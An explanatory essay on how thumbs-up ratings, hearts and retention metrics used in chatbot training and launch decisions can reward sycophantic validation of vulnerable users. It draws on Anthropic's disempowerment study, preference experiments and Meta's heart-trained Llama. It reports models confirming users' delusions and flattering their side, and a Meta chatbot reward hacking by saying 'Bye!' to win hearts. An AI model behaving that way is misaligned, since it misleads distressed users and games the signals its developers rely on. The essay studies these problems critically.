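# User ratings and engagement metrics that reward validation of vulnerable users

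## How ratings and usage figures shape a chatbot

Companies that run chatbots collect user feedback and engagement metrics. User feedback consists of direct reactions to a reply, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart. Engagement metrics measure how long conversations last, how many messages people send and how many days they are active. Companies closely watch retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. They use these figures to train the language models that write the replies, and to choose which version of a model to release. A model shaped this way can drift towards replies that people like when they read them, but a reply that someone in a crisis likes may harm them.

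In a hypothetical case, a user writes late at night that their manager humiliated them in front of the whole team, that they cannot stop shaking, and that they will resign by email before morning. They have no savings and no other job. The chatbot shows two replies side by side. In the first, it calls the decision brave, agrees that the manager is a bully and offers to write the email. In the second, it says that anyone would be shaken after such a meeting, then asks how the user would pay next month's rent and whether the email could wait until they have slept. The user gives the first reply a thumbs up. The company now has a rating that favours encouraging the resignation, but the rating does not record how the user felt the next morning.

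### From raw model to chatbot

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then turns it into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this is done for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal replies that people or existing models wrote. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the developer scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

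Training needs scores for far more replies than people could read, so developers build a reward model, a separate model that predicts how well a reply will be judged. Usually, a paid annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The scores reflect what raters tend to choose, even when they choose badly.

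Developers also limit how far this process can go, commonly by subtracting a KL penalty, which grows as the new model's replies move away from those of the model it started from. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often supplement human judgments with synthetic data generated from written specifications or constitutions, though human feedback remains central.

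Annotators are expensive. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract. Clicks from users cost the company nothing and arrive every day. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the attractions of user feedback, along with the commercial value of satisfied users and the prospect of fitting replies to each person. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), adds a more principled reason: annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and their preferences may not match those of the people the product is for. This is a reasonable point, since an annotator reading the message about the resignation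 doesn't know what the manager is like, while the user does.

But a click carries less information than an annotator's comparison, because the user usually sees only one reply. The rater is also the person who wrote the prompt. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether those should be different people to avoid sycophancy. A company can separate the two roles when it hires annotators, but not when it relies on user feedback, so the user who is shaking also judges the reply about the resignation.

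### What one more term in the reward can do

Developers rarely train on a single score. OpenAI asks, among other things, whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The simplest way to combine such scores is a weighted sum:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + w3·r3 + ...

Each r is one score for the reply, each w is the weight on that score, and R is the total that training increases. Han and colleagues published the weights from one set of experiments: 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for the predicted chance of a positive user reaction.

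We can apply those weights to the two replies about the resignation, using invented scores between 0 and 1. The cheering reply gets 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.4 for safety and 0.9 for user approval. The questioning reply gets 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Weight on user approval | Total for the cheering reply | Total for the questioning reply | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.63 | Questioning |
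| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.65 | Questioning |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | Cheering |

The order flips once the weight on approval passes roughly 0.23. The weights on helpfulness and safety haven't changed, and those two scores still favour the questioning reply. Approval can determine the order with less than a quarter of the total weight because the replies differ by 0.7 on approval, but only by 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. A signal on which replies differ widely affects their order more than its weight suggests. OpenAI gave a roughly similar explanation for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, saying that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had helped to weaken the influence of its main reward signal.

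Adding up three scores for every reply is a simplification, because the Meta team paired each reward model with its own set of prompts. The safety model scored replies to deliberately adversarial prompts, and the approval model scored replies to prompts from ordinary traffic. A message like the one about the resignation could plausibly land in the approval set, where no safety score would offset the user's likely pleasure. Any restraint would then have to come from what the model learned on other prompts and from the KL penalty.

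### Four routes from the user to the model

Companies can use data on user behaviour to reward a model during training, select its training data, decide after testing whether to launch it, or set business targets for the people who build the product.

Ratings shape a chatbot most directly when they serve as its training reward. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as part of how the company teaches its models to apply its principles, and Meta has trained on heart reactions. A developer can train a reward model to predict these ratings, or train the chatbot on them without one. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad and so doesn't need pairs of replies to compare.

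*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of improving engaging chatbots in production, covers models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or click thumbs up. The team found these predictors unsuitable as a direct reward for several reasons, two of which bear on users in distress. People tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. The predictors also relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier messages and too little on the quality of the last reply. So the team used them only as additional scores for rejection sampling, in which the model writes several candidate replies, the developer ranks them, and the best become training examples. This still favors replies that are predicted to win a thumbs up or keep the user talking, but the pressure is probably weaker, since the user-based scores are combined with others and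 apply only to replies the model already writes.

Companies can use ratings and usage figures to choose which finished model to launch. In an A/B test, the company gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. The company picks the version that people like, so user approval can shape a chatbot even if its training included no thumbs-up ratings. Because the figures are aggregates, the average goes up if a new version pleases most people a little and harms a few people badly.

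A usage target affects which experiments staff propose and which results they count as a success, although it sets no reward weight. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick at the company. A memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI also remained interested in user reactions after the April withdrawal. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that the company's chief executive called that December for "better use of user signals" in a memo that the Wall Street Journal obtained.

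OpenAI says in its defence that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT was useful. This seems right for someone who returns for help with a spreadsheet, but the figures don't distinguish that person from someone who returns because they have stopped talking to anyone else.

The routes are worth distinguishing because closing one leaves the others open. A company could remove thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its training reward and still launch whichever version brings the most people back.

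### When validation helps and when it harms

Validation here means affirming what the user feels, believes or plans, whether or not it is sound. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. A reply can validate someone without being sycophantic. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, treat the difference as one of degree, on a scale that runs from critical replies through neutral and mildly supportive ones to replies that glorify the user's point of view. In their study, about 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life and rated a chatbot's reply to each. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell. If clicks follow the same curve, they would favour moderate agreement, which is harder to notice than gushing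 praise.

Distress means signs in a conversation that the user is suffering or in crisis at the time. A vulnerable user is someone whose state or circumstances (crisis, isolation, mental illness, dependence) make them more likely to accept or act on a harmful reply. The user who wants to resign shows distress. Someone in a manic episode who writes cheerfully about putting their savings into a scheme may be just as vulnerable without showing distress. Sharma and colleagues treat vulnerability as a condition that can amplify harm, not a harm in itself. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300, a figure that can only include vulnerability that shows in the text.

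Telling a shaken person that their reaction is understandable can calm them and keep them talking. Validation can do harm when the reply also treats a doubtful belief as true or a dangerous plan as wise. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) makes a useful distinction between soothing (which includes calling the user's feelings understandable), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what caused the trouble or who is to blame). Across 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, endorsement was almost uncorrelated with soothing, so a reply's warmth is a poor guide to whether it also accepts the user's account.

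Agreeing with a user can be right. If the manager in the invented case really is a bully, agreement may reassure someone who has begun to doubt their own judgment. Chi and colleagues focus on calibration, meaning whether the reply presents an uncertain interpretation as settled or leaves room for others.

There is much less room for agreement when a user has delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should be optimised for well-being, cites reports of conversations in which users voiced fear or doubt about what they were experiencing while the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. Relatives who read the exchanges said that users came to treat ordinary supportive language as evidence for their beliefs. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) defines "unsafe empathy" as a turn that validates an emotion and also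 confirms a delusion or enables harm. Among open-source models, 73–81% of validating turns in delusional conversations met that definition, against 28–38% in matched conversations with distress alone. Both proprietary models tested stayed below 5% in either setting, so a model can evidently comfort someone without confirming the delusion.

A thumbs up does not show whether a reply endorsed the user's view or reframed it. Chi and colleagues tested something close to this by prompting a model to answer as a friend or as a therapist. Both versions soothed more than the default, but the friend version endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist version. Yet 94 American adults rated them almost equally helpful, at 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. When asked directly to look for endorsement, the same raters, by majority vote, identified only 18 of the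 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. Endorsement is hard to judge even with training, and those two annotators agreed only moderately about it. The study also covers only first replies, and its raters were reading about other people's troubles. Users discussing their own troubles have more reason to welcome agreement and are probably less able to notice it.

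## What users reward in personal and distressed conversations

People who talk to Claude can click a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The company therefore has a large record of how users rate replies about their own troubles. Sharma and colleagues classified 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025 and more than 500,000 rated ones. They wanted to know how often Claude might weaken a user's own judgment, and whether users rate it lower when that happens.

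### Three ways a conversation can weaken someone's judgment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. A transcript rarely shows whether this has happened, since someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to say so. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor behaves well.

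The user who wants to resign could encounter all three kinds. Reality distortion potential arises if the chatbot confirms, after hearing only the user's side, that the manager planned the humiliation. Value judgment distortion potential arises if the user asks whether staying would be cowardly and treats the chatbot's answer as final. Action distortion potential arises if the chatbot writes the resignation and the user sends it word for word.

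A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The table shortens the criteria and adds how common each level was among all 1.5 million conversations, using rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | Reality distortion | Value judgment distortion | Action distortion |
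|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Claude leaves a minor factual error unchallenged (1 in 60) | The user sometimes asks for its view on values (1 in 70) | The user asks for direction on small decisions (1 in 47) |
| Moderate | Claude validates a questionable belief (1 in 245) | The user regularly asks it to settle what is right or wrong (1 in 210) | The user regularly asks what to do about important matters (1 in 113) |
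| Severe | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information (1 in 1,300) | The user hands over moral judgment altogether (1 in 2,100) | The user hands over decisions across many parts of life (1 in 6,000) |

Even the most common severe form, reality distortion, appears in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

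Reality distortion came mostly from sycophantic validation and rarely from outright invention. In one group of severe cases, users described being watched or targeted, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users took each reply as proof and returned with a larger theory. Most conversations with reality distortion potential escalated this way. Conversations about values or actions were usually steadier, and users came back for another verdict or another message to send.

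Sharma and colleagues rated four conditions that might amplify harm: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority. They found severe vulnerability, meaning something like an acute crisis or an imminent threat to safety, in about one conversation in 300. Moderate vulnerability, which covers acute distress and major life upheavals, appeared in about one in 55. The more vulnerable the user, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential, and the more often there were signs that the harm had occurred. Some of this link is probably built into the criteria the classifier uses. Under them, validation is rated as more serious when the stakes are high, and mental health crises are listed as high-stakes cases, so the same agreeable sentence can get a higher severity rating when the user is in crisis.

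The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. To check the classifier, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. That is decent agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to show how often the classifier wrongly flags a harmless one. If it did so once in 2,000 conversations, these false flags would account for more than half of the severe reality distortion it reported. The first filter lowered the rates, since it dropped about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential.

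The rates also describe the Claude models of late 2025. In a later analysis, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where users sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on synthetic relationship conversations, and the model's rate of sycophancy on that topic was half that of Opus 4.6.

### What the thumbs show

Of the 563,612 ratings given to conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% were thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this baseline for all three kinds of distortion. The rate could exceed the baseline by at most about 20 percentage points, so the direction of the difference matters more than its size. Sharma and colleagues reason that if users noticed and disliked this behaviour, these conversations should have scored below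 average.

The researchers also looked for signs that a user had already come to harm, which they call actualised disempowerment. Approval stayed above the baseline where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". It fell well below the baseline where users had acted or made judgments against their own values. Typically, these users had sent a message Claude drafted to a romantic interest, relative or former partner, and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

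Anthropic describes this as a reversal, in which users like such conversations at the time but tend to rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them, except where false beliefs are involved. A narrower reading seems safer, because the definitions themselves account for some of the gap in approval. A conversation counted as a regretted action partly because the user expressed regret, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. A conversation counted as an adopted belief partly because the user was enthusiastic. The result for value judgments is weaker still, because the researchers found no confirmed example to check that classifier against. The ratings also cannot show what people thought if they acted on Claude's advice and never mentioned it.

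The result for false beliefs is still worrying for anyone who trains models on these ratings. In the cases Sharma and colleagues summarise, people ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money, and most kept their false beliefs. Users who regret sending a message may give a thumbs down, but those who still believe in a conspiracy have no reason to.

Most of the flagged conversations were probably far less dramatic than this. In the December sample, about five in six conversations flagged for reality distortion were moderate, as were nearly all of those flagged for action distortion. If the rated conversations have a similar mix, the approval result is mainly about people whose questionable beliefs Claude accepted too readily, or who kept asking it what to do and got an answer. Some of those answers may have been good. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might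 reflect a robust human desire to defer.

Timing could also explain part of the difference. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Later conversations were therefore more likely to get both a flag and a thumbs up, even if the two were unrelated. This could raise the thumbs-up rate of flagged conversations by about four points at most, because no month's rate went above 83.7%. A shift from coding towards personal topics is a less likely explanation, since the researchers found the same pattern within every subject area.

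The drift over time weakens another result more seriously. The share of mental health conversations with disempowerment potential was higher in months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development the correlation was −0.92. The mental health result would fit users seeking out disempowering conversations, but two quantities that both rise over 14 months will correlate strongly whatever the cause.

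Three other limits apply to all of the rating results:

- People choose whether to rate, and they may be more likely to do so after an unusually good or bad conversation.
- The researchers could only link a rating to the conversation as a whole. A thumbs up after 60 messages doesn't show whether the user liked the validation or something else.
- Nobody saw an alternative reply. The same user might have liked a more careful answer just as much, or more.

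The study also doesn't show how vulnerable users rate conversations. Sharma and colleagues break approval down by the kind of distortion, not by the user's vulnerability. The idea that vulnerable users reward harmful validation is therefore an inference from two findings: disempowerment potential is more common among vulnerable users, and conversations with this potential get more approval. Both could be true even if users in crisis rated such conversations no higher than other people do, because users in a stable state could account for all of the extra approval. Williams and colleagues gave some of their simulated users a preference for harmful replies, so their simulations cannot show how common that preference is among real users. The question is becoming more important for training because about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability by November 2025, up from a much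 lower share a year earlier, perhaps because people had become more willing to disclose it.

### Does a reward model share the preference?

Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are only one input to training, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model. It was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

For the test, Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invites a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision for the user. The researchers then instructed Haiku 4.5 to be as validating and directive as possible, and kept the 360 conversations in which it most often gave disempowering replies. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of these conversations without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported the distortion.

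The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which means taking N of the replies and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. The reward model has no influence when N is 1 and more as N grows, so the share of disempowering replies among those kept would rise with N if the model tended to score them higher than other replies, and fall if it tended to score them lower. For comparison, the researchers added one artificial selector that always picked a disempowering reply and one that always avoided them.

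With the real reward model, the share hardly changed. This is better than one might expect from the thumbs data, since training against this model would not obviously make Claude more disempowering. But it wouldn't correct the behaviour either, so a chatbot that already tends to decide things for people would probably keep doing so.

The researchers also published pairs of replies in which the reward model scored the disempowering one higher. In one pair, a user with a report due at 5pm has not eaten, can't concentrate and asks Claude to "just decide for me". One reply is a string of orders, starting with food, and scores 0.838. The other, which scores −0.139, also recommends eating and then returning to the report, but it tells the user that they know their situation best and asks what sounds doable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap would mean a 73% chance that a rater prefers the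 orders.

It's hard to see much harm in that reply, since the user had asked for a decision and eating lunch was a sensible one. In another pair, a father asks what to do about his daughter, who is crying in her room after a fight over homework. The reply labelled disempowering scores 1.852, against 1.226 for the other, and also urges him to find a therapist. The label evidently covers firm, reasonable advice as well as replies that confirm delusions, so a reward model that doesn't penalise such replies may be partly right. The researchers say that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before concerns about empowerment.

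Their grader also sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and such random errors tend to hide a preference in either direction. The 360 conversations are synthetic and, as the researchers note, unlike ordinary use. The test is therefore weak evidence that this reward model is neutral, but it gives no reason to think that standard training would remove the problem.

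### Experiments with agreeing and challenging replies

An experiment can assign replies at random and compare people's reactions, whereas ratings from everyday use don't show how people would have judged a different reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports three such preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. It appeared in *Science* in March 2026, after a 2025 preprint with the same title.

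In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

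The table shows how far the agreeing reply moved people's answers, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
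| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the agreeing version higher on every measure of quality, trust and likelihood of returning, but not by a huge margin. In the live chat, it scored about half a point higher for quality, while participants' belief that they had been right rose by a full point. A company that compared the two versions by user ratings would see the difference in quality but not the change in belief. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the agreeing one.

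A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Endorsing the user's actions affected both, even in a flat, machine-like style, which fits Chi and colleagues' finding that soothing and endorsing are separate. Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so many of them may have rewarded it because they thought it had judged the dispute well, not because they wanted flattery. A thumbs up from such a user would look the same as one given for an accurate answer.

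The main weakness of these experiments is that they have no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so the results may reflect participants' dislike of criticism as much as their liking for agreement. They explain that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the order of the chatbots nor the topic appeared to affect the result.

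People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging chatbot to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it had given the most objective advice. A thumbs-up rating doesn't distinguish between these reasons. More than 45% of participants preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them, so a company that released only the most popular version would give them one they had not chosen.

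People can recognise sycophancy when it is blatant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that participants rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. They noticed the difference most in uncritical agreement and fawning, and much less in how excited the chatbots sounded. Quieter endorsements are harder to recognise, and Chi and colleagues' raters often missed them.

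Some users notice the agreement and value it anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Several complained that praise for every position made its feedback meaningless, or worried that constant validation helps people justify cutting off friends and family. Others regarded it as an accessible form of therapy, and some defended it by citing established principles of psychotherapy. An agreeable reply may well comfort someone who has nobody else to talk to, and a thumbs up may accurately reflect that comfort.

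These experiments provide only limited evidence about users in crisis. Cheng and colleagues studied the general population, and none of the traits they measured, including personality and attitudes to AI, significantly changed how strongly people preferred the agreeing chatbot. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. It is therefore plausible that people in distress share the preference, but the results don't show that they hold it more strongly than others. It would be hard to justify asking people in acute distress to talk to a chatbot designed to mislead them, so direct evidence may have to come from companies that already have their ratings.

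## Training a model on positive reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on its users' reactions and tested it on the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han et al.) describes the training, which used the heart emojis that users can add to replies from Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant. The researchers aimed to increase user satisfaction and did not study users in distress, but the training had its largest effect in emotional conversations.

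### Why Meta chose hearts

The team looked for a reaction that was frequent enough to train on, easy to interpret and a sign of long-term satisfaction. They compared how well hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down predicted retention, defined as still being active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. They controlled for several differences between users, including how many prompts they sent and how often they generated images on their first day, since keen users are more likely to react and to return. People who gave hearts were more likely to come back, and the link was stronger than for thumbs up. People who gave a thumbs down were less likely to come back.

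This finding about users doesn't show that changing a chatbot's replies to win more hearts will bring more people back. Someone who already enjoys talking to a chatbot will probably both give hearts and return, and controls such as first-day activity may not fully account for that enjoyment. Han and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", and that they check its quality later by examining the models it produces.

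### Learning to predict a heart

Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages. The team built a dataset of one million examples and over-represented hearts, so that 100,000 of the replies had one. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 if the reply had received a heart or 0 if it had not. A missing heart therefore counted against a reply, although most users who leave no heart have probably not thought about giving one.

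The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, with 8 billion parameters to estimate the chance of a heart:

P[Love] = Pr(heart | conversation, reply)

During training, the model estimates the probability p that a reply received a heart. The penalty is −log(p) if it did and −log(1 − p) if it did not. For a reply without a heart, the penalty is about 2.3 if the model predicted 0.9 and about 0.1 if it predicted 0.1. The trained model serves as a reward model, and its estimate is the score.

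Because each conversation has only one reply, the model can reduce its penalty by recognising which kinds of conversation get hearts, without learning which reply is better. *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's later paper on character chatbots, found that models that predict user reactions could take this shortcut by distinguishing romantic role-play from image generation. Han and colleagues tested a related concern on a public dataset of annotator comparisons. They split the pairs, labelled each remaining reply good or bad, and found that a model trained this way was only 3% less accurate at picking the better reply. This is fairly reassuring about the method, but annotators had judged every reply in that dataset, whereas Meta AI's users react to about one in a thousand.

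P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, from conversations it was not trained on, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The team also tested whether it could predict a whole chatbot's popularity. They took ten earlier versions that Meta had compared in A/B tests, scored their replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the change in hearts in the live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

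Han and colleagues suggest using P[Love] to block any new version that would receive fewer hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that, used alone, the score would mainly capture positive tone. Users often gave hearts to factual answers they apparently believed were correct, but the score was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Its accuracy in predicting hearts therefore doesn't show that it can identify good advice.

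### Three versions of one chatbot

The team trained three versions of a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama chatbot. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training used a KL penalty and best-of-N sampling, in which the relevant reward model chose among four replies to each prompt. After about 10,000 training steps, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

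| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety test | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% at the smaller weight and 16% at the larger one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so only the gap between two scores is meaningful. The gap of 0.25 between the first and last rows means that an annotator would prefer the reply from the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time. That is a real but modest loss, and at the smaller weight the figure is about 52%.

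The safety results are harder to apply to vulnerable users. The rate of unsafe replies rose by a little over one percentage point with either weight, but the safety model was trained on adversarial prompts with harmful intent, so it would probably pass a reply that congratulates a shaken user on resigning. Han and colleagues do not report whether the versions trained on hearts agreed with users more often.

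Training on hearts reportedly made replies more cheerful and added exclamation marks, while average length changed by no more than 2%. In one published comparison, a user tells the chatbot that their day is going badly. Both versions express sympathy and offer to listen. The version trained without hearts then asks what is on the user's mind, while the version trained on them says that tough times are temporary and lists places to get help. Someone in a crisis might need that list, but the chatbot offers reassurance before the user has said what is wrong.

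A reply can evidently get a high P[Love] score by encouraging the user to change as well as by agreeing with them. One high-scoring example, apparently a reply to someone who had written about "thug life", is effusive but urges the person to leave that life and build a different future. Meta published too few examples to show whether encouragement to change or agreement is more common among high-scoring replies.

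Among the ten most common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Hearts were also especially common in these kinds of conversation in the training data. The increase in relationship support could mean that the chatbot's replies became kinder and more useful, or that it took people's side more often. To learn what the training had changed, the researchers read replies and measured positive sentiment with a classifier. They acknowledge that this approach lacks the nuance to catch finer changes. It easily detects cheerfulness but can miss the chatbot agreeing with one side of a quarrel.

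### How few hearts steer the model

The 28% increase amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million messages, and the 9.7% increase to only 97. Even with the most popular version, 998,720 messages in every million received no heart, and the experiment did not measure what their readers thought of the new tone. Some may have liked it without reacting, and others may have found it grating.

Explicit feedback is scarce elsewhere too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, found that users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Hearts are even rarer, so a company would need about 100 million messages to collect the 100,000 in Meta's dataset.

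When few people react, those who do have a great deal of influence. Suppose one group of users writes 2% of all messages but gives hearts ten times as often as everyone else. This group would supply about 17% of the hearts, so its tastes would have a disproportionate influence on the reward model. The company then uses that reward model to train a chatbot that answers everybody. Han and colleagues mention "AI bonding" as one area where hearts cluster, so people who are emotionally attached to the chatbot may well be such a group. Some of them are probably lonely or otherwise vulnerable, but Meta did not publish who gave the hearts or how many each person gave.

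The small numbers also make the weaker result, the 9.7% increase, less certain than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%, but that calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial. Meta randomised users rather than prompts, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. If chance put a few more of these users in one group, they could produce much of a 97-heart difference. The 28% increase, with an interval from about 19% to 37%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

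### Goodbyes and missing questions

Training on hearts also taught the chatbot to say goodbye at the wrong moment. In one example, a user greeted the version with the smaller weight, and it replied that it was nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish several times, the version with the larger weight said "Bye!" after each message. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model raised its measured reward in a way its designers did not want.

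This happens because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot is saying goodbye anyway. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, and P[Love] learned this association. Training a chatbot to score highly on P[Love] therefore rewards it for saying goodbye, which is easier than making every conversation satisfying.

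Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at the smaller weight, although they describe the answer to the greeting as "reward-hacky" and "bye" became almost three times as common at that weight. The goodbyes explain very little of the 28% increase in hearts. Even if the added farewells had earned hearts at twice the average rate, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone. This is more worrying for a developer than the goodbyes, because anyone who reads the transcripts can see that "Bye!" is a strange answer to gibberish, whereas an overly reassuring reply to an unhappy user looks like good service.

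Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts. The researchers counted questions at the end of a reply, such as "How can I help you further?", and many of those are probably filler. But a question can also be the most useful part of a reply, as when the user who wants to resign before morning needs someone to ask how they will pay the rent. People may be slow to reward such questions. *CharacterFlywheel* reports the same problem with thumbs up: users often ignored an early clarifying reply and rated the final answer, so models trained to predict their clicks scored long answers higher than questions.

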